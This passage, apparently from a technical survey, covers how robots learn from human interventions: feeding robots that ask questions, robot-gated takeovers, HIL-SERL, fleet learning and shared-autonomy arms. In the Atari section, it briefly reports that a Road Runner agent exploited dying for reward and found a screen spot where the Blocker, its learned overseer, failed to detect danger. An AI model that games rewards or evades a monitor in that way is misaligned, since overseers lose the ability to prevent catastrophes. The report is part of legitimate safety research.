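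### A feeding robot that decides when to ask

ThriftyDAgger's formula also treats every switch as equally burdensome, but a question may annoy the user more when it is hard or when they have just answered another. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) tried to predict this burden for people who eat with a robot's help. Their robot picks up pieces of food with a fork, which it can hold at three tilts and two rotations. It learns from experience which of these six actions suits each food, and it can also ask the user which one to try.

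To measure how demanding it is to answer a robot's questions, Banerjee and colleagues ran an online study with 14 people who had mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who simulated one-sided paralysis, and 89 people without limitations. The first group included people with cerebral palsy, spinal cord injury and spinal muscular atrophy. Participants answered questions every one or two minutes and rated how demanding each one was. The questions ranged from naming a food in a picture to explaining why the robot had failed to pick up a piece of melon. In some rounds, participants also had to add numbers or transcribe a video, because people who eat with a robot's help may be watching television or talking.

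The researchers combined these ratings into a workload score between 0 and 1:

workload = 0.4 × mental or physical demand + 0.2 × time pressure + 0.4 × effort

The average was 0.40 for the people with limitations and the therapists, and 0.36 for everyone else. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was almost 0.3.

A linear model then predicts a user's workload at time t:

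WLₜ = γ·WL₀ + Σ wᵢ·qₜ₋ᵢ + w₀

WL₀ is the user's workload at the start. Each q describes whether the robot asked a question in a 10-second period, how hard the question was, what kind of answer it needed and what else the user was doing. Training sets the weights γ, wᵢ and w₀. The model needs no sensors on the user's body.

The robot weighs this prediction against its uncertainty about the food. For each action it has an estimated chance of success and a margin of error. It calculates a performance gap G by comparing the action that looks best with the runner-up:

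G = (runner-up's estimate + its margin) − (best action's estimate − its margin)

The robot asks the user if G > w × predicted workload, where w is the weight given to workload. Suppose the best action has an estimated success of 0.7 with a margin of 0.2, and the runner-up has 0.6 with a margin of 0.3. The runner-up could be as good as 0.9 and the best action as bad as 0.5, so G, the most by which the runner-up could beat the best action, is 0.4. With w = 1, the robot asks the user if their predicted workload is 0.3, but tries its own choice if it is 0.5.

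Banerjee and colleagues tested the robot with 19 people, who ate banana, carrot and cantaloupe and answered questions by voice. The robot mostly asked about the banana, which is soft and needs a tilted fork, and handled the other two foods by itself. Its success rate was 26% higher than that of a robot that never asked, and the change in users' workload was 47% lower than with a robot that always asked.

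Only one of the 19 participants had a mobility limitation, a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis who rated the workload as low for every version, including the one that always asked. The researchers suggest that the questions were easy and that someone who often asks others for help may not mind them. The 47% reduction was therefore measured mostly on people who don't need a feeding robot.

### When fewer questions mean less food

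Banerjee and colleagues used simulations to show what can happen when the robot takes disabled users' workload into account. They trained three versions of the workload model on different groups and gave each to the same robot. They averaged success over all attempts to pick up a piece of banana or carrot.

| Workload model trained on | Share of foods the robot asked about | Success |
|---|---|---|
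| 89 people without limitations | 0.867 | 0.670 |
| Everyone | 0.667 | 0.503 |
| 14 people with limitations and 3 therapists | 0.333 | 0.336 |
| None (never asks) | 0 | 0.292 |
| None (always asks) | 1 | 0.727 |

With the model based on disabled users and therapists, the robot asked far fewer questions, but its success fell by half, to little more than that of a robot that never asks. On the researchers' combined score for success and workload, it did no better (0.342) than a robot that never asks (0.354) or one that always asks (0.359), and these differences are well within the simulation's uncertainty.

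The drop is surprisingly large for two groups whose average ratings differed by only 0.04, but the models exaggerated that difference. If the robot always asked, the model for people without limitations predicted that their workload would fall by 0.27 during a meal, while the model for people with limitations predicted a rise of 0.5. The second model had only 705 ratings, compared with 4,272 for the first.

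Leaving disabled people out of the data gave worse results in another simulation, in which the researchers used the disabled users' model to score the robot's decisions. The combined score was 0.269 when the robot relied on the model for people without limitations and 0.373 when it relied on the model trained on everyone.

It is probably better to let the user decide how to weigh success against workload. In the simulations above, success had a weight of 0.7 and workload 0.3. With the disabled users' model, raising the weight on success to 0.8 increased success from 0.336 to 0.560, and the robot asked about 80% of the foods. A user may prefer this setting when she is hungry but not when she is in the middle of a conversation. If the robot asks fewer questions to spare her without telling her, it makes this choice for her, and she may notice only that it drops more food.

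### Requests that change as the policy improves

A fixed threshold for requesting help can also become unsuitable as training progresses. Suppose a car requests help whenever its uncertainty exceeds 0.2. Early in training, its uncertainty might average 0.3, so it would request help almost constantly. Later, the average might fall to 0.05, and the car would rarely request help, even when it was about to crash.

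*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai et al., 2025) reports that, in the driving simulator MetaDrive, a fixed threshold on uncertainty did not match people's decisions to intervene. Its method instead learns a rule that imitates those decisions and adjusts as the policy improves. The decision is harder for the rule than for a human supervisor, who can compare the car's action with her own. The rule has only the situation and the car's action as inputs, and must infer from them whether she would object. It also needs examples of human interventions to imitate, so if she regularly overlooks a fault, the rule may learn to do the same.

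*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses a policy that plans a short sequence of movements at a time from camera images. It searches a memory of successful runs for moments that looked similar and checks whether the planned movements resemble the ones made then. A plan passes only if the comparison holds for every camera and both of the robot's arms. AutoIntervene sets the thresholds for this check from successful demonstrations that the policy has not trained on, and recalibrates them after every round of training. A person takes over after two failed checks in a row, and the policy resumes after two passes in a row.

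While the policy is in control, AutoIntervene searches only the next stretch of the matching runs in its memory, because a folded towel may look the same at two stages that need different movements. After a human correction, it searches the whole memory, because the person may have completed part of the task.

Tang and Zhi compared AutoIntervene with an operator who decided when to take over and hand back, on seven real two-armed tasks such as folding a towel and packing a box. The first policy succeeded 30.9% of the time. After two rounds of corrections, the average was 80.0% with AutoIntervene and 68.6% with manual switching, though manual switching was slightly better on two of the tasks. AutoIntervene used an average of 123 seconds of extra human control per task, compared with 180 seconds for manual switching. Ten more full demonstrations took about 466 seconds, and raised success only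 to 56.0%, so AutoIntervene used about 74% less control time than the demonstrations did. These times exclude the operator's waiting time beside the robot.

Human control was lower still in UniIntervene++, but Lin and colleagues report that the robot needed help on 56% of training steps. Nearly all of that help came from two automated helpers, one that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path and one that follows a programmed plan for the task. A scheduler learns which to use and receives a small penalty each time it uses one. It also sets aside periods without automated help to test what the policy can do alone. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control grew from 36% to 91% as it learned.

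The saving depends heavily on the programmed plan. Success fell to zero on both tasks the researchers checked when the robot had neither the plan nor human corrections to replace it. In a home, someone would have to write a plan like this for each new task. A person also has to watch the robot and be ready to override it, mostly early in training, and the 0.77% of steps under human control does not include the time spent watching.

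### When should the machine start the intervention?

Robot gating works when the machine can detect that it needs help, it can wait safely, and a person can answer in time. A feeding robot often meets all three conditions. It can detect that a piece of banana is unfamiliar, and the banana stays on the plate while the user answers. A one-word answer also saves the user from having to move the fork herself, one control mode at a time.

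The robot should ask the user before it starts a risky movement, because there is no time for a question once the fork is 3 cm from her lips. She also needs a way to stop the arm herself, since the robot won't ask about a mistake it hasn't detected.

Sometimes the robot can infer what it needs to know without asking the user. Many feeding robots wait for the user to open her mouth or press a button before each bite, which is awkward during a conversation. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani et al., 2025) predicts how many seconds remain until the next bite, using a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone on the throat to detect chewing, talking and head movements. The robot moves the food closer if the prediction is below a threshold the user has chosen, and stops if it is above. In tests with 15 people without motor impairments, most preferred this to opening their mouths or getting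 bites at fixed intervals. Two people with motor impairments also used it successfully at home.

A driver on a motorway is in a much worse position to answer a request for help. The timing of the request also matters. In one test of AutoIntervene, the experimenters moved a box by 5 cm so that the robot would miss it. AutoIntervene called for help in all 10 runs and raised no false alarms in 10 normal ones, but a call counted as successful if it came up to 3 seconds after the failed grasp. A robot can try again after a missed grasp, but a car at 30 m/s travels 90 metres in 3 seconds and may crash before the request comes.

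The more basic difficulty is that a car can't request help with a danger it hasn't recognised. Kenny and colleagues' planner did not take the cyclist into account, so a request based on its own risk estimate would probably never have come. Better detection would make such cases rarer, but it wouldn't reduce the driver's work by the same amount. If a robot arm predicts 18 of the 20 mistakes it would make during a meal, its user has only two left to correct with the joystick. But a driver whose car predicts nine of the ten dangerous mistakes it would make in a year still has to watch all year for the tenth.

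Requests can still help a driver who is already watching, because people take over sooner after an alert, but the requests need to be accurate. In the test with the box, two older methods requested help unnecessarily in 80% to 90% of normal runs, and a driver who got that many false alarms would soon ignore them. If the requests are always accurate, the driver may start to rely on them and watch less. Supervised driving therefore has to remain human-gated, with requests as an addition.

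Robot gating suits a car better when the car can wait for a person. A driverless taxi that has stopped safely can ask a remote assistant which way to go around a parked lorry, and a simulator can pause until the person has taken the wheel. Questions about past driving can wait until the car is parked. It could then ask the driver whether a takeover prevented a crash or was only for comfort. Answering would take a few seconds and help engineers decide what the policy should learn from the takeover.

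## Which deployment settings suit learning from interventions?

The value of learning from interventions depends largely on where the machine operates. A setting suits the approach if it meets six conditions:

1. Someone is watching the machine.
2. Errors become visible early enough for the person to prevent harm.
3. The person can do the task better than the policy, or can at least recognise when it is failing.
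4. The controls can carry the correction.
5. The same kinds of error recur often enough to teach the policy.
6. Someone can check an update before anyone relies on it.

### What goes wrong when a condition is missing

If nobody is watching a robot, nobody intervenes, and the log records every mistake as acceptable behaviour. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes a "human bottleneck", in which tiredness, slow reactions and labour costs limit how long people can supervise training and how many robots they can supervise. This is less of a problem for a wheelchair user, who watches her robot arm anyway when it holds her drink, than for a delivery company, which has to pay someone to watch its robots.

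The person also needs enough time to notice an error and act, but some errors give no warning. A gripper can squeeze a paper cup slightly too hard with no visible sign until the cup collapses. The user can then only correct what the arm does with a crushed cup, which doesn't teach the arm how firmly to hold a full one.

A person who does the task worse than the policy can teach it little by taking over. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a group of two-armed robots that learned to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. Six people controlling the robots remotely succeeded 75% of the time, while a policy trained on demonstrations and corrections had already reached 79%. These people could still see whether the box was properly packed, so methods that only need someone to judge success or failure remained usable. Feedback from someone who can't recognise failure either,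 perhaps because the gripper blocks her view, adds only noise.

Inadequate controls distort the correction. If a user wants to tilt a cup but her joystick is in the mode that moves the gripper, the log records a sideways movement instead. Muscle and brain signals are even harder to use. Hagenow and colleagues note that such input usually can't complete the task until software has refined it. The software then produces part of the recorded correction, so a policy trained on it is partly learning from its own output. Even a capable operator can have trouble when taking over. *ROVE* cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch at takeover made the hand jump abruptly and performance got worse afterwards.

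Engineers can account for controls that are only partly reliable. *BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict how a person would correct each proposed action and how consistent that correction would be in each direction of movement. The policy has to stay close to the human's corrections where they are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. A user with steady sideways corrections but erratic wrist corrections could then teach the arm mainly about sideways movement.

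An error that occurs once gives the policy a single example, which may not be enough to identify the cause. If nobody can check an update, a fix for one error may introduce another, which is why the release rules for cars exist. More frequent updates don't necessarily speed up learning. On the phone-packing task with 16 robots, sending the robots a new policy every 500 training steps led to 86.7% success, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500.

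### How much data does each setting produce?

Suppose a person uses an assistive arm for 20 tasks a day, and it fails at 10% of them. If she corrects every failure, she makes 2 corrections a day. Now suppose 10,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day, and their drivers take over once every 100 miles. Together the cars cover 300,000 miles a day, and their drivers take over 3,000 times. Each driver takes over only about once every three days, less often than the user corrects her arm, so the car maker gets more corrections only because it pools them across many drivers.

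| | One assistive arm | 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections per day | 2 | 3,000 |
| Corrections per year | 730 | 1,095,000 |
| Time to collect 2,200, as in LfDI's highway task | 3 years | 18 hours |
| Average wait for an error behind 1% of corrections | 50 days | 48 minutes |

Two corrections a day are far too few to retrain a neural network, but they can adjust a few personal settings, such as how close the arm holds a cup. Suppose the arm holds the cup too far away, and the user pulls it closer by an amount that varies by about 1 cm from one time to the next. The average of four corrections is then typically off by 0.5 cm, so the arm could have a good estimate after two days. Other people's corrections would help less than her own with this setting. Farhadi and colleagues note that the signals people use to control assistive devices vary a lot between users and even within one user,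 and they recommend personal calibration that continues during use.

The base policy in these settings can still be trained on pooled data. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training on corrections from a single robot sometimes made the policy worse on the three harder tasks, possibly because it had adapted to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits. However, the researchers tested every policy on two robots that had supplied no training data. A personal arm only has to work in its owner's home, so the same specialisation might do no harm there.

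A car maker, by contrast, has plenty of data, but its quality is mixed. If the company filtered its takeovers as strictly as Wang and Zhou did theirs, it would keep about 1,130 of the 3,000 it records each day. It can discard the rest, train on several weeks of data at once and test the result before release. Training offline adds little delay, because the company couldn't install an untested policy the same day anyway.

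Pooling has limits too. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the benefit of human corrections levelled off on two tasks as the number of robots grew, and it reversed on a third, which involved fastening screws into a stool. One possible reason is that people could not supervise so many robots well.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Corrections become rarer as a policy improves, but someone still has to watch between them. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied how much human time this can take. They trained programs to play three Atari games and chose one outcome in each that must never happen, even during training. In Pong the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders the player must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner the player must not lose a life on the first level.

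A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the program playing it was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the program received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over from the person.

The programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't stop. A player can score more in that game by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting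 the training labels, and the retrained Blocker allowed a twentieth as many deaths.

Programs that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but whose actions nobody blocked, kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, the likely cause was forgetting. Even after the program had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action continued to vary between one in a billion and three in ten. A robot arm or car could forget a correction in the same way if its recent data no longer includes the error. DAgger and HG-DAgger help prevent this by retraining on all the data collected so far.

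Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C with a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N

The human time required is t × ρ × N, where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and N is the number of example catastrophes the Blocker needs. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives a little over four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching, or most of a year at eight hours a day. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the estimate is at least a year.

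The same reasoning applies to cars. Suppose engineers want 120 examples of a mistake that happens once every 10,000 miles. At an average of 30 mph, someone has to supervise 40,000 hours of driving. That is about 20 years of full-time work for a paid safety driver, but 10,000 owners would cover the distance in four days of ordinary driving. The owners' supervision costs the company nothing, though it is less reliable.

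Oversight was easier in the games than it would be on a road because the researchers could slow the games down and chose only catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent. The overseer therefore did not need to be skilled at playing. Some dangers in driving require earlier action, such as slowing down before an icy bend.

### HIL-SERL in the workshop

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested takeovers under much better conditions. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns one task at a time. An operator first spends around five minutes steering the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These examples train a classifier to recognise a finished task. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. Next, the arm practises by reinforcement learning, rewarded only when the classifier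 detects success, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or runs into trouble. Takeovers are long and frequent at first and become shorter and rarer as the policy improves.

The tasks included inserting memory cards, assembling an IKEA shelf and fitting a timing belt with two arms. The final policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, and the timing belt policy took 6. Imitation policies, in most cases trained by HG-DAgger with a similar number of interventions, averaged a 49.7% success rate and 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for the final policies.

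Corrections were essential for some tasks and unnecessary for others. When Luo and colleagues replaced corrections with extra demonstrations, 200 in all, success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for a car dashboard that two arms had to fit together. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. Flipping is hard to correct mid-movement, and so is whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, which the robot also learned to do perfectly, with 30 demonstrations and no live corrections. When a person can't correct the robot through its controls, it can still learn by trial and error, provided that it can detect its own success and that failures have minor consequences.

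Failures had minor consequences in the workshop because the operator watched throughout, a compliant controller kept contact gentle, and a script or a person reset the scene after each attempt. But a wheelchair user can't pick up a dropped cup hundreds of times. Even 100 successes in 100 trials are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, which would mean about four failures a week at 20 tasks a day.

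HIL-SERL did less well when Lin and colleagues ran it on five other tasks, averaging 83.67% success. On towel folding it succeeded 75% of the time, and a person had to control the arm for 77% of the training steps.

### What researchers have achieved since

Some research has reduced the amount of human control. Liu's system, AutoSERL, uses a single demonstration to guide the robot's exploration and help it recover when it gets into trouble. In Lin and colleagues' tests, people still had to control it for 14.29% of steps, and its success rate was 73.67%, lower than HIL-SERL's. UniIntervene++ improved on both figures with the help of its programmed plans.

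*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on the pooled experience of 16 two-armed robots that restocked shelves, packed shoes, and made tea, juice and cocktails. Each robot sent its attempts and any human takeovers to a central computer, which returned a new policy every 50 training steps. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of data, the average score was 0.95. That average combines success rates for restocking with marks for each completed step of the longer tasks, so it doesn't mean the robots finished 95% of their tasks. On the longer tasks, the policy scored 0.91, compared with 0.73 for HG-DAgger and 0.68 for demonstrations alone. Such rapid updates are reasonable where a bad one might spill a drink, but not where it could cause a collision.

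*Learning from Fleet Experience* used human corrections only early in training. Across five tasks, demonstrations brought average success to 36.3% and corrections raised it to 81.0%. After that, people only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. For each failure, software took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end, searched the successful attempts for similar moments, and trained the policy more often on the robots' actions in those moments. Average success rose to 97.3%, about 17 percentage points above the human operators' rate.

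The phone-packing robots needed a large group to improve. With 96 robots, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, but with eight it fell below the starting level, possibly because eight robots had too few successes to match the variety of failures. A single arm in a home could benefit from a policy trained on a large group's data but couldn't produce that data itself.

### How seven settings compare

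The verdicts in this table are judgements based on the six conditions, since no experiment has compared all seven settings.

| Setting | Someone watching | Time to act | Person can judge | Adequate controls | Errors recur | Update can be checked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop assistive arm | Yes | Usually | Yes | Partly | Common ones | Personal settings | Good for personal settings |
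| Feeding inside the mouth | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | With difficulty | Poor; use feedback between bites |
| Powered wheelchair | Yes | At low speed | Usually | Usually | Yes, on daily routes | Personal settings | Good indoors at low speed |
| Pavement delivery robot | At a cost | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes, if pooled | Yes | Good away from crossings |
| Supervised driver assistance | Unreliably | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if pooled | Yes | Good source of data, weak safeguard |
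| Test car with a safety driver | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Common ones | Yes | Good |
| Driverless taxi with remote help | Only on request | Only if it can wait | Yes | For advice | Yes, if pooled | Yes | Good for advice, poor for steering |

A tabletop arm usually meets the conditions on time and judgement. It is limited mainly by its user's controls and the small number of corrections, so at home it should learn only the user's personal settings.

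**Feeding inside the mouth** does not suit learning from interventions because the user has too little time to intervene and too few ways to signal. If she turns her head, the robot can't tell whether she wants it to withdraw the fork or tilt it. Errors may recur at every meal, but repeating them to gather data would be unacceptable. The robot should instead learn from her answers before a bite and her comments after it.

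A **powered wheelchair** mainly moves forwards or backwards and turns, so the user can express a whole correction with a joystick, which she can't do for a robot arm. She also passes through the same doorways every day. The time she has to intervene depends on the chair's speed. If the chair heads for a door frame 1.5 metres away, she has 1.5 seconds at 1 m/s and 3 seconds at 0.5 m/s. A user who needs 2 seconds to react can prevent the collision only at the lower speed. Near stairs and kerbs, a single late correction could cause a fall, so the chair needs a separate safety check there. Hagenow and colleagues include an assistive wheelchair among the systems that filter the user's commands for safety.

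A **pavement delivery robot** is slow and can usually wait, except at road crossings, where stopping halfway may be more dangerous than continuing. A remote operator can have full control of its movement. Methods such as PVP4Real, from *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), already train mobile robots from interventions, and a company can pool the corrections from all its robots. The main obstacle is the cost of watching the robots, which grows if each one needs its own operator.

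**Supervised driver assistance** produces the most data, but its supervision is the least dependable. Engineers can filter the takeovers and train on them offline, but they can't assume that a driver approves of the system's behavior when she doesn't take over, or rely on her to catch an untested policy's faults.

A **test car** comes closest to meeting all six conditions. The safety driver's job is to watch, and they can make any correction with the steering wheel and pedals. The company can ask the driver about each takeover afterwards and send the car through a difficult junction repeatedly until the policy has enough examples. However, test fleets produce few takeovers. At one takeover per 100 miles, fifty cars that each drive 200 miles a day would produce 100 a day, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones.

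A **driverless taxi** has nobody watching it constantly, so remote help can't prevent a sudden swerve. Remote help suits problems that the car detects while it can safely wait. These problems recur across the fleet, and engineers can test in simulation whether a new policy handles them without requesting help. The company has to find the other mistakes in recordings and crash reports.

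## How do assistive robots learn from their users' corrections?

A wheelchair user who controls a robotic arm under shared autonomy steers it continuously, so the log doesn't show where a correction begins. When she pushes left, she may be steering towards her cup or away from an object she doesn't want, or her hand may have slipped. The software has to work out which, because it should carry out an ordinary command, revise its goal if the goal was wrong, and smooth out a clumsy movement. If it stores a movement caused by her tremor as a correction, the arm learns to reproduce the tremor.

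### Blending and goal inference

A common arbitration rule for assistive arms is a linear blend:

u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot

Here u_human is the velocity she commands with the joystick, u_robot is the velocity the software commands, and α is the weight on the software's command, between 0 and 1. With α at 0.25, if she commands 8 cm/s left and the software commands 4 cm/s forward, the arm moves left at 6 cm/s and forward at 1 cm/s.

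To choose a useful velocity, the software needs an estimate of her goal. Many systems start with a list of objects she might want and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one after every push. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, use this version:

new P(goal) ∝ P(push | goal) × old P(goal)

P(push | goal) ∝ exp(β × (progress towards the goal − effort))

Progress is how much closer the push brings the gripper to the goal. β describes how precisely the person steers. The higher it is, the less often she pushes away from what she wants.

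Suppose a blue cup is 20 cm ahead of the gripper and 15 cm to the left, and a red cup is 20 cm ahead and 15 cm to the right. Both are 25 cm away, and the software gives each a probability of 0.5. The user pushes left, and the gripper moves 1 cm. It is now 0.59 cm closer to the blue cup and 0.61 cm further from the red one. The effort of the push is the same for both goals, so it cancels out. With β = 1 (for distances in centimetres), the push is exp(0.59 + 0.61) = 3.3 times as likely if she wants the blue cup as it is if she wants the red one. The probability of the blue cup rises to 3.3 / (3.3 + 1), or 0.77, and a second push to the left raises it to about 0.92.

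This calculation gives a shaky push the same weight as a deliberate one, and only β limits how much a shaky push changes the probability. With β = 5, a single push would raise the probability to 0.998, which is far too high for someone with a tremor.

### When the robot is sure of the wrong goal

Many systems increase α as the software becomes more confident, so a confident mistake also gets the most weight.

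Suppose she wants a napkin that is to the left of the blue cup and isn't on the list. Her first pushes to the left make the blue cup look almost certain. Once the gripper is level with the cups and has passed the blue one, another push to the left moves it 1 cm further from both. That push is equally likely under either goal, so the probability of the blue cup doesn't fall. The calculation only compares the cups with each other, so it can't represent the possibility that she wants neither.

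The software now steers right, back toward the blue cup, while she pushes left. If both commands are at full speed and α is 0.8, the arm moves right, against her, at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of full speed. If α is 0.5, the arm doesn't move.

*SARI*, by Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, describes a real case in which a person tried to open a drawer with a robot arm whose only known goals were a notepad and a roll of tape. The drawer and the notepad were both in front of the arm, so the assistance helped at first. When the person turned towards the drawer, the arm kept pulling towards the notepad until it got stuck between the conflicting commands.

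Suppose the user and the robot each give a command proportional to the distance left to their own goal. The commands cancel, and the arm stops, at a point whose distance from her goal is α times the distance between the two goals. If the goals are 20 cm apart and α is 0.6, the arm stops 12 cm from the one she wants. Engineers can cap α to reduce this error, but she then has to do more of the steering on every task.

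Software can also reinforce its own guess about the goal if it counts the arm's movement as evidence. When the arm moves towards the blue cup, the software rates the blue cup as more likely, and α rises. Jonnavittula and colleagues avoid this by estimating the task from the person's commands, without the robot's contribution.

### Two early copilots

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) does without the list of goals. Its software, called a copilot, uses Q-learning to estimate, by trial and error, the total future reward of each action, given the situation and the person's current input. Part of the reward is for things any pilot would want, such as staying upright, and the rest depends on whether the person's task succeeded. If pushes to the left have usually come before successful landings on the left, the copilot learns that leftward actions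 are more valuable after such a push.

A copilot that always took the most valuable action would often ignore the person, and people steer badly when they can't see the effect of what they do. Reddy and colleagues therefore used a compromise:

1. The copilot estimates the value of every action and subtracts the value of the worst one.
2. It keeps the actions whose value is at least (1 − τ) times the best.
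3. From these it carries out the action most similar to the person's.

The tolerance τ ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the best action has a value of 10, the person's has a value of 3, and another action similar to the person's has a value of 7. With τ = 0.6, the cut-off is 4, so the copilot rejects the person's action and carries out the similar one. With τ = 0 it would always take the best action, and with τ = 1 it would always carry out the person's.

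Twelve people tested the copilot in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot had the craft's position and speed but not the location of the flags, so it depended on the player for that. Each person flew 30 times alone and 30 times with the copilot. All twelve landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot. Player and copilot together also landed in the right place more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often. Players found the copilot good at preventing crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and they felt that it stabilised the craft so much that it slowed the descent.

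Four people then flew a real quadrotor drone. They had to land it on a pad with its camera facing a chosen object, and only they knew which object. Here τ was 1 while the person was pressing a key, which gave them full control, and 0 otherwise, which gave the copilot full control. People typically turned the camera first and then let the copilot fly to the pad. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence "mainly anecdotal" because the group was small.

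Their simulations suggest that training a copilot on its own user matters most when that user's input means something unusual. One simulated pilot only fired the side thrusters towards the landing site and never used the main engine. It was signalling a direction without really flying, as someone with a very limited input device might do. It landed successfully 46% of the time with a copilot trained on its own signals, but between 0% and 10% of the time with copilots trained on other pilots or on none. A pilot with slow reactions did about as well with a copilot trained without any pilot (29%) as with one trained on its own flying (31%).

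Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, approached the problem from the other side. Their copilot starts from the person's command and adds a correction of its own:

u = u_human + u_correction

Training minimises the copilot's average correction while keeping a safety score above a threshold. The score penalises crashes and leaving the flight area but doesn't include the pilot's goal, so the pilot can change goals at any time without disrupting the copilot. If a pilot descends at 0.8 m/s but the craft can safely descend at only 0.5 m/s, the ideal correction slows the descent by 0.3 m/s and leaves the sideways movement unchanged.

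Training the copilot took 100 million time steps, far too many for a person to take part in, so Schaff and Walter recorded novices, used behaviour cloning to imitate each one, and trained the copilot with the imitations. Sixteen people then tested it in Lunar Lander and succeeded 90% of the time on average. Reddy and colleagues' participants had succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time, but their version of the game had different controls and a different difficulty. The same copilot also helped people fly to a floating target, a task it had not trained on.

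Sixteen people also flew a simulated drone. Eleven crashed significantly less often with the copilot, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. To steady the drone, the copilot often overrode the pilot's commands, and more flights ran out of time. In an extreme case in simulation, a copilot trained with a slow-reacting pilot reduced that pilot's crash rate from 23% to 1% but also reduced the success rate from 68% to 6%. An assistive arm could fail in the same way if it kept a spoon steady but never let it reach the user's mouth.

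Both systems are now dated, and both tests involved aircraft. Reddy and colleagues adjusted their copilot to each person during the study, but Schaff and Walter's did not learn from its users. Later researchers have worked on robotic arms that keep learning while their owners use them.

### SARI and the tasks a user repeats

Someone who lives with a robot arm opens the same fridge every day. SARI, short for Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction, uses this repetition to learn tasks that nobody programmed in advance. It has three neural networks:

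- The encoder turns the user's commands so far into a compact description of the task.
- The policy uses that description and the arm's position to choose the robot's action.
- The discriminator judges whether the current behaviour resembles anything in earlier recordings, and its output sets α.

The encoder and the policy train together by predicting the user's next command from the beginning of a past recording. The discriminator trains on real recordings and on artificially distorted copies that represent unfamiliar behaviour. The system adds the new recording to its data after each use and retrains before a later use.

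If the user steers towards something new, her commands stop resembling the old recordings, so α falls and she gets control back. Her new movement then becomes an example for next time. SARI can therefore learn from a correction without having to classify any particular push as one.

Jonnavittula and colleagues calculated how far the arm could end up from a new goal. Let d be the distance between the old goal and the new one, σ₁ the variation in the user's earlier commands and σ₂ the variation in her current ones. Then:

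expected α = exp(−d² / (2(σ₁² + σ₂²))) / √(2π(σ₁² + σ₂²))

largest expected error = expected α × σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) × d

When the expected α exceeds the engineers' upper limit, the largest error is simply that limit times d, as in the earlier example. With σ₁ and σ₂ both at 0.1 (in metres) and a limit of 0.6, the formulas give:

| Distance from old goal to new goal | Expected α | Largest expected error |
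|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.6 (at the limit) | 6 cm |
| 20 cm | 0.6 (at the limit) | 12 cm |
| 30 cm | 0.30 | 4.5 cm |
| 50 cm | 0.005 | 0.1 cm |

The software performs worst when a new goal is close to a familiar one. It easily distinguishes a cup on another table from the usual cup, but may mistake a glass beside the usual cup for the cup. The calculation assumes the networks have learned the old behaviour perfectly. In simulations, the measured errors were close to or below the values given by the formula.

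Ten non-disabled people tested SARI by steering a real robot arm with a gamepad. They first reached for two objects that the robot already knew. SARI reduced their steering time about as much as Bayesian goal inference did, although SARI had learned the goals from recordings and the Bayesian system had been given their positions. The participants then reached for a cup and opened a drawer nine times each, and SARI retrained after every three attempts. After SARI had trained on six examples of opening the drawer, people had to steer significantly less than they did without help. SARI still assisted when they returned to the earlier reaching tasks.

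A second study compared SARI with CASA, an earlier system that also learns from demonstrations and tries to recognise unfamiliar tasks. Ten more non-disabled people dropped a lemon into a pan, poured soup and stirred, with α limited to 0.6. When they attempted a task that the robot hadn't learned, CASA misclassified it as one it had learned, so its α stayed close to the limit, and people took longer than they did without help. SARI's α was much lower, and nine of the ten participants preferred SARI. However, to save time, the researchers trained both systems on demonstrations from experts, so the study tested how well SARI recognises tasks and returns control, but not how well it learns from the participants.

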